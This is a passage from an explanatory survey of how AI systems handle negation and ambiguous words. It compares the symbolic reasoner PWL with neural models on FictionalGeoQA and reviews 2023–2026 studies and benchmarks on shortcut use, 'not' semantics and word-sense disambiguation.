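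PWL's parser produced more suitable formulas but covered only 79.8% of the dataset. Saparov and Mitchell had not yet written rules for some constructions, such as questions embedded in longer sentences, and the parser could not handle spelling or grammatical mistakes. If the 79.8% refers to questions, PWL could parse 479 of the 600 and answered 259 of those correctly, or 54%. A complete grammar would have helped, but most of PWL's 341 wrong or missing answers would have been to questions it could already parse.

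Pairing PWL's parser with a prover separates the parser's contribution from that of the reasoning method. The parser led to 54 correct answers with the prover Vampire and 259 with PWL's own reasoning. The provers did poorly because PWL's formulas rely heavily on sets. For example, PWL represents "there are eight planets" as a statement that the set of planets has eight members. To use such a formula, a prover needs general axioms about sets, and those axioms imply infinitely many further statements, nearly all of them irrelevant. For almost every question, the number of possibilities grew so fast that the prover made no progress.

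PWL avoids this search because it can assume new axioms, which let it quickly build a first explanation and then improve it by sampling. This makes its answers less secure than a prover's. A proof shows that the conclusion follows from the prover's formulas, while PWL's answer depends on whether it has sampled the theories that matter. If it misses a good explanation of the correct answer, it can choose a wrong answer without making any invalid step.

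PWL has one clear advantage over UnifiedQA for studying shortcuts, because its theory and proofs are in a formal language that people can read. If PWL answers "River Elsuir", a tester can check whether its theory contains the rule about 400 kilometers and whether the proof uses it. UnifiedQA returns only the name of the river, so the tester has to infer its method from how it does on other questions.

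### Objections to the comparison

PWL's developers also built the test on which it scored highest, and some of their choices in designing the test suit PWL. Including ordinary pronouns, for example, would probably have lowered PWL's score more than UnifiedQA's.

However, if Saparov and Mitchell had wanted to fit PWL to the test, they could have scored much higher than 43%. They had access to all 600 questions and could have added grammar rules until the parser covered every sentence. Instead, they left a fifth of the dataset uncovered and reported a subset on which PWL scored zero. Deliberate tuning therefore seems unlikely, but they may have chosen the features of the test, such as subjective definitions, partly because they expected a symbolic system to do well on them.

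The handwritten grammar contains a great deal of knowledge about English that a neural model has to learn from text. This helps explain why the method needs only 55 training sentences, compared with the huge amount of text behind T5, an efficiency that Saparov and Mitchell present as a strength. They call writing the rules tedious, but they are right that the rules can be reused for new topics, since vocabulary changes between astronomy and geography more than sentence structure does. A larger variety of sentences would still require more rules, and the missing fifth of FictionalGeoQA suggests that the grammar was far from finished even for simple encyclopedia text.

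Saparov and Mitchell also set the probability model's parameters partly by hand, choosing values that seemed reasonable and adjusting them on small examples while debugging. Their penalty of 2,000 for a repeated name works when a passage has only one Bill, but it would cause trouble in a passage about two cities called Springfield, where the correct theory has to repeat the name.

The most serious limitation today is the age of the neural systems. UnifiedQA and the T5 systems date from 2020, before models routinely wrote out their reasoning. For the newer GPT-4, Raza and Milic-Frayling list accuracies on generated ProofWriter questions that require five steps. It scored 52.7% when it answered directly and 68.1% when it reasoned in writing first, where guessing would give about 33%. With their translation method and Z3, the same model reached 98.0%. These figures can't be compared with PWL's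 100% on the Birds-Electricity questions because the questions are different, but they show that a much stronger general model could still have trouble with stated rules.

Models have improved a great deal since then, as the results for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini described earlier suggest. The leading models of late 2026 would very likely beat both PWL and UnifiedQA easily on FictionalGeoQA.

Nobody seems to have published results for a newer model on FictionalGeoQA. Searches for the dataset's name in late 2026 found none, although they were not exhaustive. Saparov's code page for PWL, *Probabilistic Worldbuilding from Language*, lists only the two original experiments. Anyone who runs the test now should change the names and numbers in the passages, in case the model has trained on the originals.

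## Negation: what "not" means and whether systems apply it

A system's score doesn't show whether it got a question with "not" wrong because it ignored the word or because it gave the word a meaning that the test's designers didn't intend. The second happened to PWL, which lost points on the circuit questions because it used classical logic.

### What "not" can mean

Suppose a harbor has three ferries, the Ada, the Bess and the Cora. A notice gives two facts: "The Ada is licensed. The Bess is unlicensed." A visitor wants to know which ferries are not licensed.

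Under classical negation, "not P" holds only if the text establishes that P is false. The answer is then only the Bess, because the notice doesn't establish whether the Cora has a license. Under negation as failure, the strategy that returned all three rivers in the Wulstershire example, "not P" holds if P can't be proved. The answer is then the Bess and the Cora, because there is no proof that the Cora is licensed. As with GeoQuery's database, this strategy makes sense only if the notice is a complete register.

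The notice also has a negation inside a word, the "un-" in "unlicensed", which linguists call affixal negation. A system that overlooks the prefix will take the Bess to be licensed and, under classical negation, find no unlicensed ferry. Spelling doesn't reliably identify such words. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) points out that an initial "a" negates in "atypical" but not in "attention". Two negatives don't always cancel out. In an example from *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), "not unattractive" does not imply "attractive".

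Finally, the answer can depend on the scope of "not", which is the part of the sentence it applies to. Compare two claims about the ferries:

¬∀x (ferry(x) → licensed(x))

∀x (ferry(x) → ¬licensed(x))

The first means that not every ferry is licensed, which is true because of the Bess. The second means that every ferry lacks a license, which is false because of the Ada. The two differ only in the position of the negation sign. The English sentence "Every ferry is not licensed" can express either claim.

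### Why negation exposes shortcuts

"What rivers in Wulstershire are major?" and "What rivers in Wulstershire are not major?" differ only in the word "not". A system that ignores "not" gives the same answer to both, so it can't get both right unless the correct answers happen to be the same. This makes negation convenient for testing with paired questions.

Negation also changes which conclusions follow. "The man owns a dog" implies "The man owns a mammal", but "The man does not own a dog" does not imply "The man does not own a mammal", because he might have a cat. The reverse inference is valid, since a man who does not own a mammal does not own a dog. A system that has learned to replace a word with a more general one will be right about the first pair and wrong about the second.

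Language models can also get negation wrong because they learn by predicting words, and "Madrid" is a likely word near "the capital of Spain" with or without a "not". Negation is fairly common in their training text. Tan and Blanco cite estimates that it occurs in over 28% of sentences in books and about 9% of those in Wikipedia. But a sentence with "not" often has many correct continuations, since thousands of cities are not the capital of Spain, so the model gets little practice at predicting a single correct one.

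A system can pass a negation test without applying the negation. Negative words can become cues to a label, as in MNLI, and when a question contains two negations, ignoring both can give the right answer, as in the river question. The tester has to include items on which ignoring the negation gives a wrong answer.

### Early tests, 2022 and 2023

CondaQA, a 2022 reading test from Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, asks questions about passages that contain a negation. Each question is asked about the original passage and three edited versions, one that paraphrases the negation, one that changes its scope and one that removes it. Tan and Blanco list scores for models from that time, including UnifiedQA-v2, a later version of the neural model that competed with PWL. It answered 66.7% of the questions correctly but was right on all four versions in only 30.2% of the groups.

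The results by type of edit suggest why. UnifiedQA-v2 was consistent 64.0% of the time when the edit was a paraphrase, 43.7% when it changed the scope of the negation, and about 46% when it removed the negation. A paraphrase doesn't change the answer, so a system that makes little use of negation will do best on paraphrases.

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) tested negation inside words in *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*. They asked models whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible and supplied the two facts needed to answer: the athlete's sport and the sport in which the action happens. The sentence was plausible if the sports matched. In most versions the people and sports were invented, so a model might have to judge a sentence about a player of "turboglide".

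Each prompt gave the model three worked examples before the test item. In the hardest version, the examples used a word such as "plausible" or "reasonable", and only the test item used the negated form, "implausible" or "unreasonable". The prefix reversed the correct answer.

LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, scored 99.0% when the examples and the test item both had the negative prefix, but 4.9% when only the test item had it. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was getting nearly every answer backwards. It must have compared the two sports correctly and then answered as if the prefix weren't there. The smaller LLaMA-7B's score of 49.5% is less revealing, because that model answered "no" to everything.

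GPT-4 was the only one of the 14 main models to beat guessing on the hardest version of the sports task, scoring 66.6%. However, it scored 56.7% on the same invented material without negation, because it answered "no" to nearly every item. It apparently struggled more with the invented sports, or with what counts as plausible, than with the prefix.

Truong and colleagues examined whether larger models handle negation better. In one of their tests, a model continued sentences like "Ibuprofen isn't a type of", and a continuation such as "medicine" counted as an error. They measured the errors with a weighted hit rate:

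hit rate = (probability of the wrong words among the top k) ÷ (total probability of the top k)

If a model's three most likely continuations are "medicine" at 20%, "food" at 10% and "drug" at 10%, the rate is (20 + 10) ÷ 40, or 0.75. The actual rates were all below 0.15, but they rose with model size, and the smallest model in the GPT-Neo family had the lowest. Truong and colleagues connect the rise with larger models' tendency to memorize more of their training text. This difference in memorization also weakens the comparison between large and small models, since a small model that never learned that ibuprofen is a medicine can't make the mistake.

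Their inference tests don't have this problem. Models had to decide, for example, whether "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had" implies that some people have not had them. Model size made almost no difference, and most scores were below chance. Only models fine-tuned to follow instructions did better than chance, so the kind of training seems to have mattered more than size.

### Is negation inside words harder?

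Small models seem to do worse on affixal negation than on negation by a separate word such as "not". In Tan and Blanco's results on CondaQA, RoBERTa answered 57.2% of the questions correctly when the negation was a single word and 51.3% when it was affixal. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the figures were 60.5% and 56.4%.

Tan and Blanco then trained several models further on Wikipedia to read one sentence and predict whether the next would contain a negation. They collected 214 negative words and phrases, of which 167 were words with a negative affix, such as "unable", 36 were other single words, such as "not" and "forbid", and 11 were longer phrases, such as "no longer". Training on the affixal examples raised RoBERTa's CondaQA accuracy from 54.1% to 68.0%, while training on the other single words raised it to 65.2%.

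They conclude that affixal negation is the most useful kind to train on and that the gains come from learning about negation specifically. RoBERTa's results cast doubt on the second conclusion. As a control, they trained the models to predict whether one sentence follows another, a task that doesn't involve negation. This lowered the other models' scores but raised RoBERTa's to 63.9%, so about 10 of the 14 points it gained may have had nothing to do with negation.

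The evidence for the first point is a little stronger. With six expressions of each kind in equal numbers, the affixal ones still came first for all four models on CondaQA, but they led longer phrases by only 0.1 to 1.9 points. The original advantage probably came largely from variety, because a model that sees 167 different words can't rely on recognizing "not". None of the models had more than 3 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether leading models have the same weakness.

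### Four readings of the same rules

All these tests assume one correct meaning of "not". *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a benchmark, NAF-Bench, that gives a model a set of rules, names one of four readings of "not", and asks whether a statement is true under that reading. All four readings are versions of negation as failure, and they can give different answers only when the rules are circular.

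Here is one of their examples, with ferries in place of letters:

- The Ada sails if the Bess sails.
- The Bess sails if the Cora does not.
- The Cora sails if the Dora does not.
- The Dora sails if the Bess does not.

The simplest reading treats the question of whether the Ada sails as a search for a proof, as in the programming language Prolog. To show that the Ada sails, the program has to show that the Bess does, which requires trying to prove that the Cora sails and failing. That attempt leads to the Dora and then back to the Bess, so the search never ends.

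The second reading, called well-founded, allows a third value, "undefined". It starts from two extreme guesses. If no ferry sails, every "does not" condition holds, so the rules make all four sail. If all four sail, none of those conditions holds, so the rules make none sail. A statement is true if the rules support it even under the second guess, and false if they do not support it even under the first. No statement that a ferry sails passes either test, so all four are undefined. With longer sets of rules, the procedure repeats with improved guesses.

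The last two readings use stable models. A stable model is a complete scenario that the rules reproduce exactly. If the Bess sails, then the Cora must not sail, so the Dora must, but the Dora sails only if the Bess does not. If the Bess does not sail, then the Dora sails, so the Cora doesn't, so the Bess does. Both cases end in contradiction, so there is no stable model.

On the credulous reading, a statement is true if it holds in at least one stable model. Here there are no stable models, so the answer is no. On the skeptical reading, a statement is true if it holds in every stable model. With no models there are no exceptions, so the answer is vacuously yes.

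| Reading | Condition for "The Ada sails" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof search | The search finds a proof | Never finishes |
| Well-founded | The rules support it under both guesses | Undefined |
| Credulous | It holds in at least one stable model | No |
| Skeptical | It holds in every stable model | Yes |

A circle with an even number of negations can instead have two stable models. If the Ada sails when the Bess does not, and the Bess sails when the Ada does not, then only the Ada sails in one model and only the Bess sails in the other. "The Ada sails" is therefore true on the credulous reading and false on the skeptical one.

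Bao and colleagues generated 120 sets of rules like these, with longer chains and additional facts, and used logic programs to compute the correct answer under each reading. A quarter of the sets had no circle, so all four readings gave "yes". The models chose between "definitely yes", "definitely no" and "cannot be determined". The third option also covered searches that never finish. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent. Its last row, calculated from the answer key, is the score for always giving the most common answer.

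| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | Proof search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 |
| Most common answer | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The three open models scored between 31% and 74%, so none of them scored above the last row on any reading. A system could get 75% without using the rules by answering "yes" whenever the prompt names one of the stable-model readings and "cannot be determined" otherwise. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can't have relied on such a shortcut, because they made no mistakes.

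The skeptical reading allows another shortcut. A system that follows the chain of rules without detecting the circle will answer "yes", which is correct under this reading for circles with no stable model. Llama 3 got 25 of 30 such items right, but only 2 of the same 30 under the credulous reading, where the answer is "no". A program searched the systems' working for the deciding fact, that no stable model exists. It found this fact in none of Llama 3's 25 correct answers and in all 30 of Claude Sonnet 5's answers.

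o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, made a subtler mistake on the well-founded items. It recognized that the statements in the circle were undefined, but then treated "undefined" as "false" when it applied the next rule.

The three open models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to open models in general. A newer one, Gemma 4 31B, scored between 78% and 100% on the four readings in a different, harder version of the test. Training can help smaller models too, but the gains may not carry over to new wording. After fine-tuning on worked solutions to well-founded items told as brief stories, one small model improved from 18 to 40 correct answers out of 44. On the same items in abstract wording, it fell from 30 to 28.

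Bao and colleagues also ran the 120 sets without naming a reading. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each other on every set. They answered "yes" if there was at least one consistent scenario and the statement held in all of them, and "cannot be determined" otherwise. This policy matches none of the four readings, but it is sensible and close to the argument by cases in the circuit example.

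The perfect scores come from rule sets of a single size, with circles of three or four rules. They don't cover classical negation, because the rules could not express that something is false.

### Asking for a wrong answer

The second major study of 2026, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found much worse results with much simpler questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues inserted a negation into questions from six existing datasets. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", and any city other than Madrid would be a good answer. They used four forms of negation, "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", producing 105,048 pairs.

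They counted only pairs in which the model had answered the original question correctly. Another model judged whether the new answer meant the same as the old one, and whether it was at least the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question asked for one. In a small sample, its judgments about whether the answer was repeated matched people's 98% of the time.

| Model | Repeated the original answer | New answers of the right kind |
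|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 97.8% |

Larger Gemma 3 models repeated themselves less than smaller ones, whereas Truong and colleagues found the opposite trend with incomplete sentences in 2023. But size alone doesn't explain the results, since Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

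Claude Sonnet 5 still repeated its answer in 65% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 68%, on SynthWorlds questions, which used invented names for people and places and came with a supporting passage. Memorized facts therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The six open models mistakenly repeated an answer more often when they had initially been more confident of it. Models also gave certain answers to negated questions especially often, and they did worse when one of these was the answer they had to avoid. For example, a model that often answers "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital will do well on Spain and badly on France.

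### How a model suppresses the old answer

Yoon and colleagues then looked inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. These models keep a list of numbers for each word of the prompt and update it in a series of layers. Components called attention heads carry information from one word's list to another's. Other units, which the study calls neurons, work on one list at a time. The model forms its answer in the list for the last word of the prompt.

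To trace the effect of "not", the researchers ran the model on both versions of a question, copied part of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and measured how far the model's preference moved between the old answer and the new one. The direct route from "not" to the end of the prompt accounted for only 1.3% of the difference. More of the effect went through the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", before reaching the end.

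By the middle layers, "not" had shifted the numbers at the end of the prompt in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Yoon and colleagues averaged this shift over many examples and subtracted it:

h′ = h − βd

Here h is the list of numbers for the negated question, d is the average shift, and β sets how much of the shift to remove. With β = 1, Gemma 3 12B went back to its original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without the intervention, even though the word "not" was still in the prompt. This is good evidence that the shift helps cause Gemma's change of answer. The same intervention had little effect on Llama (19.7%, compared with 19.6% without it) and a modest effect on Qwen, so other models may represent negation differently.

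After the shift, three things happen:

- Some attention heads take less information from the word "Spain", which weakens "Madrid".
- Other heads take more from "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Certain neurons favor a particular city, such as "Paris".

To check that these components matter, Yoon and colleagues reset five heads and 256 neurons to the values they had for the question without "not". Gemma 3 12B then returned to its original answer in 56% of cases, compared with about 5% without the reset. Resetting randomly chosen components had very little effect.

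The network can rule out Madrid without using the fact that Madrid is the capital. It weakens one answer and strengthens a default answer, which is usually correct because almost any other city will do. This is a shortcut in the sense used here, and it explains why the model may fail when the default is the answer it should avoid. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts in which people first retrieve the original meaning and then work out what to exclude. However, they ran no experiment with people, and they acknowledge later research in which the two steps overlap.

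The same changes occurred when the model failed, but they were weaker. The share of one head's attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36% in the original question to 9% when the model went on to change its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated its answer. Yoon and colleagues took 606 cases in which the model had repeated its answer and doubled the change in the 256 neurons. The model then repeated its answer in only 59% of them.

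They attribute the failures to suppression that is too weak to overcome a strongly supported answer. The evidence that suppression is too weak is good, but the evidence that the original answer is more strongly supported in these cases is weaker. In their measurements, the heads supported the original answer no more strongly in the failures than in the successes. "Promoting Paris" also oversimplifies what the neurons do. Doubling their effect worked mainly by making the original answer much less likely, and it made the alternative slightly less likely too.

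Yoon and colleagues tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on negated questions with suitable alternative answers, but the model apparently learned a new shortcut, which was to rely on a few stock replies. When the original answer was not the model's default answer, fine-tuning raised the rate at which it changed its answer from 53% to 95%. When the original answer was the default, the rate fell from 34% to 19%.

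### Why Claude Sonnet 5 passes one test and fails the other

Claude Sonnet 5 is the only model tested on both tasks. It made no errors with the four readings of "not" but repeated its answer on about 40% of the negated questions. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna don't conflict, because they are different models.

One possible explanation is written reasoning. A model that writes "The capital is Madrid, so I need another city" can then use that fact to exclude Madrid. The responses that Bao and colleagues reproduce show Claude Sonnet 5 working through the rules one at a time before answering. Yoon and colleagues don't report whether reasoning was on for the two closed models, and their experiments on the open models examine answers formed directly at the end of the prompt. If Claude also answered immediately in their tests, the two studies measured different things.

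The questions are also very different. Each NAF-Bench question names a rule for "not" and has one correct answer. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands of correct answers and no obvious purpose. Someone who received it in a message might well assume it was a typo and reply "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues screened their questions for grammar and clear meaning but told the screening model not to reject unnatural ones, so "What is never the capital of India?" could stay in.

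The wording of a negated question can greatly affect accuracy. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on what follows from words like "probably" and "must", turning off written reasoning where they could. Some questions began "Is it incorrect that" and others "Is it not correct that", with the same content and expected answer. Across all models, accuracy was 52.3% with the first wording and 33.6% with the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy dropped from 78.5% to 17.5%.

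With two possible answers, 17.5% is far worse than guessing. The model answered "yes" to 84.5% of the questions with "not", but to only 23.5% of the others. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that she left?" usually invites agreement, and a person who thinks she left would say "yes". Hasan and colleagues recognize this ambiguity. Many of the model's "errors" may come from reading an oddly phrased question in the normal way. The negative prefix was easier than "not" here, probably because "incorrect" doesn't allow that reading.

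A similar misunderstanding could explain part of Yoon and colleagues' result, but probably not all of it. A model that treats the "not" as a typing error should repeat its answer whether or not that answer is one of its favorites, but favorites made a clear difference. The effect of confidence fits both explanations, since a model that is more confident about Madrid has more reason to treat the "not" as a mistake. Favorites may also tend to be well-known answers that the model is confident in, so the effects of confidence and favorites are hard to separate.

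The river question is more natural. A person might want to know which rivers are not major, and the passage gives a rule for deciding. The 40% figure therefore poorly predicts how Claude Sonnet 5 would do on FictionalGeoQA. A better test of the disagreement would give one model the same questions with reasoning on and off, and would include a natural version such as "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain." If the model still answered "Madrid", a typing error would no longer plausibly explain the answer.

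## Ambiguous words: choosing the meaning the text requires

Ambiguous words are harder to check than negation, because their meaning can change while the word stays the same. In "Norvale has a city", "has" means that the city is inside the state. In "Norvale has an area of 90,000 square kilometers", it introduces a measurement. A system that used the first meaning in both sentences would treat the area as another place in Norvale.

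### Kinds of ambiguity

Several different things can leave the meaning of a sentence open:

- In homonymy, one form has unrelated meanings. A "bank" can hold money or border a river.
- In polysemy, the meanings are related. The computer mouse got its name from the animal, and both uses of "has" above connect a state with something that belongs to it.
- In structural ambiguity, the words can group in more than one way. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" leaves open which of them had the telescope.
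- In vagueness, the meaning is clear but its boundary isn't, as with "major" rivers.

"The largest state" fits none of these neatly, because it leaves out the measure, which linguists call underspecification. Once a reader knows whether the writer means area or population, the answer is exact, which isn't true of "major". In a test, the phrase causes the same problem as an ambiguous word, because the state with the most land may not have the most people.

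### The common-meaning shortcut

The shortcut here is to choose a word's most frequent meaning regardless of context. It works well on ordinary text. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) used a test with 4,861 ambiguous words, each shown in its sentence. For each word, a system has to choose from the meanings listed in WordNet, a large dictionary database. Always choosing the most frequent meaning was right 61.6% of the time.

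Language models also tend to favor common meanings. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on "may" and "must", which can express permission or duty, as in "you must leave", or likelihood, as in "you must be tired". The larger models trained on general text preferred each word's dominant meaning and did better on it, although extra context helped them considerably.

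To catch the shortcut, an item has to require the less common meaning. It also has to contain enough information for a reader to recover that meaning, or it merely punishes a reasonable guess. The following invented item tries to do both. The passage gives these figures:

| State | Area (km²) | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Norvale | 90,000 | 1 million |
| Estmark | 40,000 | 3 million |
| Hollin | 70,000 | 2 million |
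| Perrow | 30,000 | 5 million |

It then continues: "Estmark is larger than Norvale. Which is larger, Hollin or Perrow?"

Estmark has less land than Norvale but more people, so "larger" must refer to population here, and the answer is Perrow. If the first sentence instead reads "Norvale is larger than Estmark", "larger" must refer to area, and the answer is Hollin. A system that always takes "larger" to mean area answers Hollin both times. The two versions contain the same words, so counting matches between the question and the passage can't distinguish them. The item assumes that a writer will use "larger" in the same sense from one sentence to the next, and it seems fair to expect a reader to assume this too.

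A test item can also be unfair if it doesn't specify how finely to distinguish meanings. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) examines a task in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In one pair, both uses of "club" refer to an organized group, so the expected answer is "same". A model answered "different" because one was a social or sporting club and the other an administrative body. That answer is defensible, since the task didn't specify how close the meanings had to be.

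Zhou and colleagues tested six open models with and without a list of the word's possible meanings. The list shows how the dataset separates one meaning from another. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Distinctions | Response | No meanings listed | Meanings listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Answer only | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| Broad | Explanation first | 78.5 | 84.9 |
| Fine | Answer only | 67.7 | 71.9 |
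| Fine | Explanation first | 66.8 | 71.4 |

The list raised the average in every row, though the smallest Mistral model fell from 73.0% to 61.5% on broad distinctions when it explained itself first. Zhou and colleagues point out that the definitions also give a model information about the word, so the gain doesn't come only from knowing how fine the distinctions are. Writing an explanation helped with broad distinctions but slightly hurt with fine ones, perhaps because a model that looks for differences between two sentences will always find some.

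### How a symbolic parser can use the passage

PWL, the symbolic system that Saparov and Mitchell built, can interpret "Estmark is larger than Norvale" much as a reader does. Suppose its parser proposes two logical forms:

area(Estmark) > area(Norvale)

population(Estmark) > population(Norvale)

PWL works back from the words to a meaning that fits its theory, so the probability of each reading is proportional to

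p(words | logical form) × p(logical form | theory)

The first factor reflects how people usually phrase things. If it is four times as high for the area reading, it would by itself lead PWL to the common-meaning shortcut. But the theory already contains figures for both states that make the area reading false. PWL could keep that reading only by assuming that there are two states called Estmark or two called Norvale, and it penalizes repeated names so heavily that it strongly favors the population reading.

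This method has two weaknesses. First, the parser passes on only its most probable logical forms, so PWL never checks an unusual reading against the theory if it isn't among them. Second, PWL's probability model treats each sentence as independent of the others once the theory is fixed, which would probably make it get this item wrong. PWL would record that Estmark has more people than Norvale, but not that this writer uses "larger" for population. Both readings of the question about Hollin and Perrow would then fit the theory, and PWL would presumably answer Hollin because its parser favors area. Saparov and Mitchell leave a model of context to future work.

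PWL led the neural model by only three questions on FictionalGeoQA's ambiguity subset, so the result shows little about how often PWL benefits from what it has read.

### Noticing, resolving and asking

Studies of ambiguity often merge three abilities: noticing that a phrase has more than one meaning, resolving it from context, and asking the user when the context isn't enough. Being good at one doesn't guarantee the others. People often resolve "bank" without noticing that it is ambiguous, and a system could recognize both readings of "larger" and still choose the wrong one. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) separates the first two by asking models in one task whether a sentence is ambiguous and in another what it could mean.

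Resolving an ambiguous word has the most to do with reasoning, but only on some items. If "river" is next to "bank", a system can find the right meaning by association, which is close to word matching. The same is true of "has", because the noun after it usually shows which meaning is intended. In the Estmark item, a system has to compare figures before it can interpret the word, so picking the right meaning requires inference.

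### How well models resolve ambiguous words

When given the possible meanings, recent models nearly always choose the correct one. In Philippov and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.9%. These differences are too small to be meaningful.

Philippov and colleagues tested whether the order of the options helped the models. WordNet lists common meanings first, and in the main test the models received them in that order. When the order was random, the first option was correct only 25.2% of the time, but the accuracy of five models fell by an average of only 0.23 points. Philippov and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect an understanding of meanings rather than a shortcut based on frequency or position. The experiment rules out a shortcut based on position but not one based on frequency, because a model could know from its training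 which meaning is most common and find it anywhere in the list.

The most common meaning was wrong for 38.4% of the words, but GPT-5.5 made errors on only 4.4% of all the words. Even if every error was on a word with a less common meaning, it still got 34.0 out of every 38.4 of those words right, or 89%. That figure depends on a revised answer key. Philippov and colleagues had experts review the words on which versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the earlier key, and the corrections tended to favor the models. With the earlier key, the minimum is 79%. GPT-5.5 therefore can't have been relying mainly on the shortcut of choosing the most common meaning, though it is still true that even the strongest systems are imperfect on rare or subtle meanings, as *Inspicio* (2026) reports in its summary of earlier research.

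Older, specialized systems relied to some extent on choosing the first meaning listed for a word, partly because of their training data. They had learned from SemCor, a collection of 226,036 words that people had labeled with WordNet meanings. People gave 73.7% of these words the first meaning listed, while GPT-5.5 gave it to 68.1% when it relabeled the collection. Philippov and colleagues retrained three of the systems on the new labels and tested them on text labeled only by humans. Accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points on words with a less common meaning and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on the rest. The human labelers had apparently chosen the first meaning too often, and the systems had learned to do the same.

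Many of the remaining errors involve distinctions that experts can't draw reliably either. Three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 disputed words, and all three chose the same meaning for only 35.5% of them. In one sentence, for example, a scientist "says" something. WordNet separates expressing something in words from uttering it aloud, but the text doesn't show whether he spoke or wrote. On the 307 disputed words that stayed in the test, GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.1% to 87.0% when Philippov and colleagues merged closely related meanings. Any merging raises scores because it leaves fewer ways to be wrong, but random mergers of the same size raised them by only 9 to 10 points.

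These results are for multiple-choice questions about single words. A question-answering system gets no list of meanings and must then reason from the one it chooses, so its accuracy could be lower. However, "has a city" and "has an area" differ far more clearly than most of the disputed meanings, so a strong model that fails one of FictionalGeoQA's questions about them has more likely failed at something other than choosing between them.

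Sometimes the context favors one meaning without settling it. A 2026 shared task, in which many teams worked on the same problem, used short stories containing a homonym. Five people per story rated the plausibility of a given meaning from 1 to 5, and systems had to predict the average (*SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, 2026). *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) reports that, with a detailed prompt, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.731 with people's and met the task's standard for closeness to the human average on 79.4% of the stories. That is decent for a model from 2024, but it doesn't tell us much about models from late 2026.

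### What happens inside a model

Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, measured how homonyms affect a model by inventing some. They used two collections of simple text, one of recipes and one of children's stories. In each, they replaced pairs of unrelated words, such as "marmalade" and "structure", with a made-up word, "structalade", that had both meanings. They did this for up to 50 pairs and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the altered text. In some versions they replaced only half the occurrences, so the original words remained as synonyms.

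When Regneri and colleagues replaced every occurrence, the models became slightly better overall at predicting the next word. When they replaced half, there was no significant change. They attribute the improvement to the smaller vocabulary, and the gain does closely track the reduction in vocabulary. But some of the gain may be an artifact of how GPT-2 splits an invented word like "structalade" into several pieces. Once the first piece has appeared, the others are easy to predict, so every replacement adds a few easy predictions to the score.

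Accuracy was lower only in passages that contained the homonyms, and lower still in passages that contained the surviving synonyms. Because these comparisons are between different passages, part of the gap may be unrelated to ambiguity.

Even these tiny models defaulted to the more common meaning. In a neutral sentence such as "This is another structalade, like the other one", the model's internal numbers were closer to those for whichever original word had been more frequent. When the sentence ended with "like the other marmalade" instead, the numbers shifted toward the marmalade meaning in the middle layers. The models could therefore correct their default, at least when the context named the right meaning.

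In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed real words through three larger networks, GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They used pairs of sentences such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". At each layer, they compared the two lists of numbers for "bear", using a distance that is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. They also compared the next words each list would predict.

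In Qwen, the typical distance between the lists rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell back to 0.42, while the predictions kept diverging and differed most at the end. Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers still carry the difference in meaning, in a form that the distance barely reflects. Search programs that treat two texts as similar when their lists of numbers are close together could therefore miss such differences. A tester also can't show that a model has confused two meanings just by finding that its internal numbers for them are similar.

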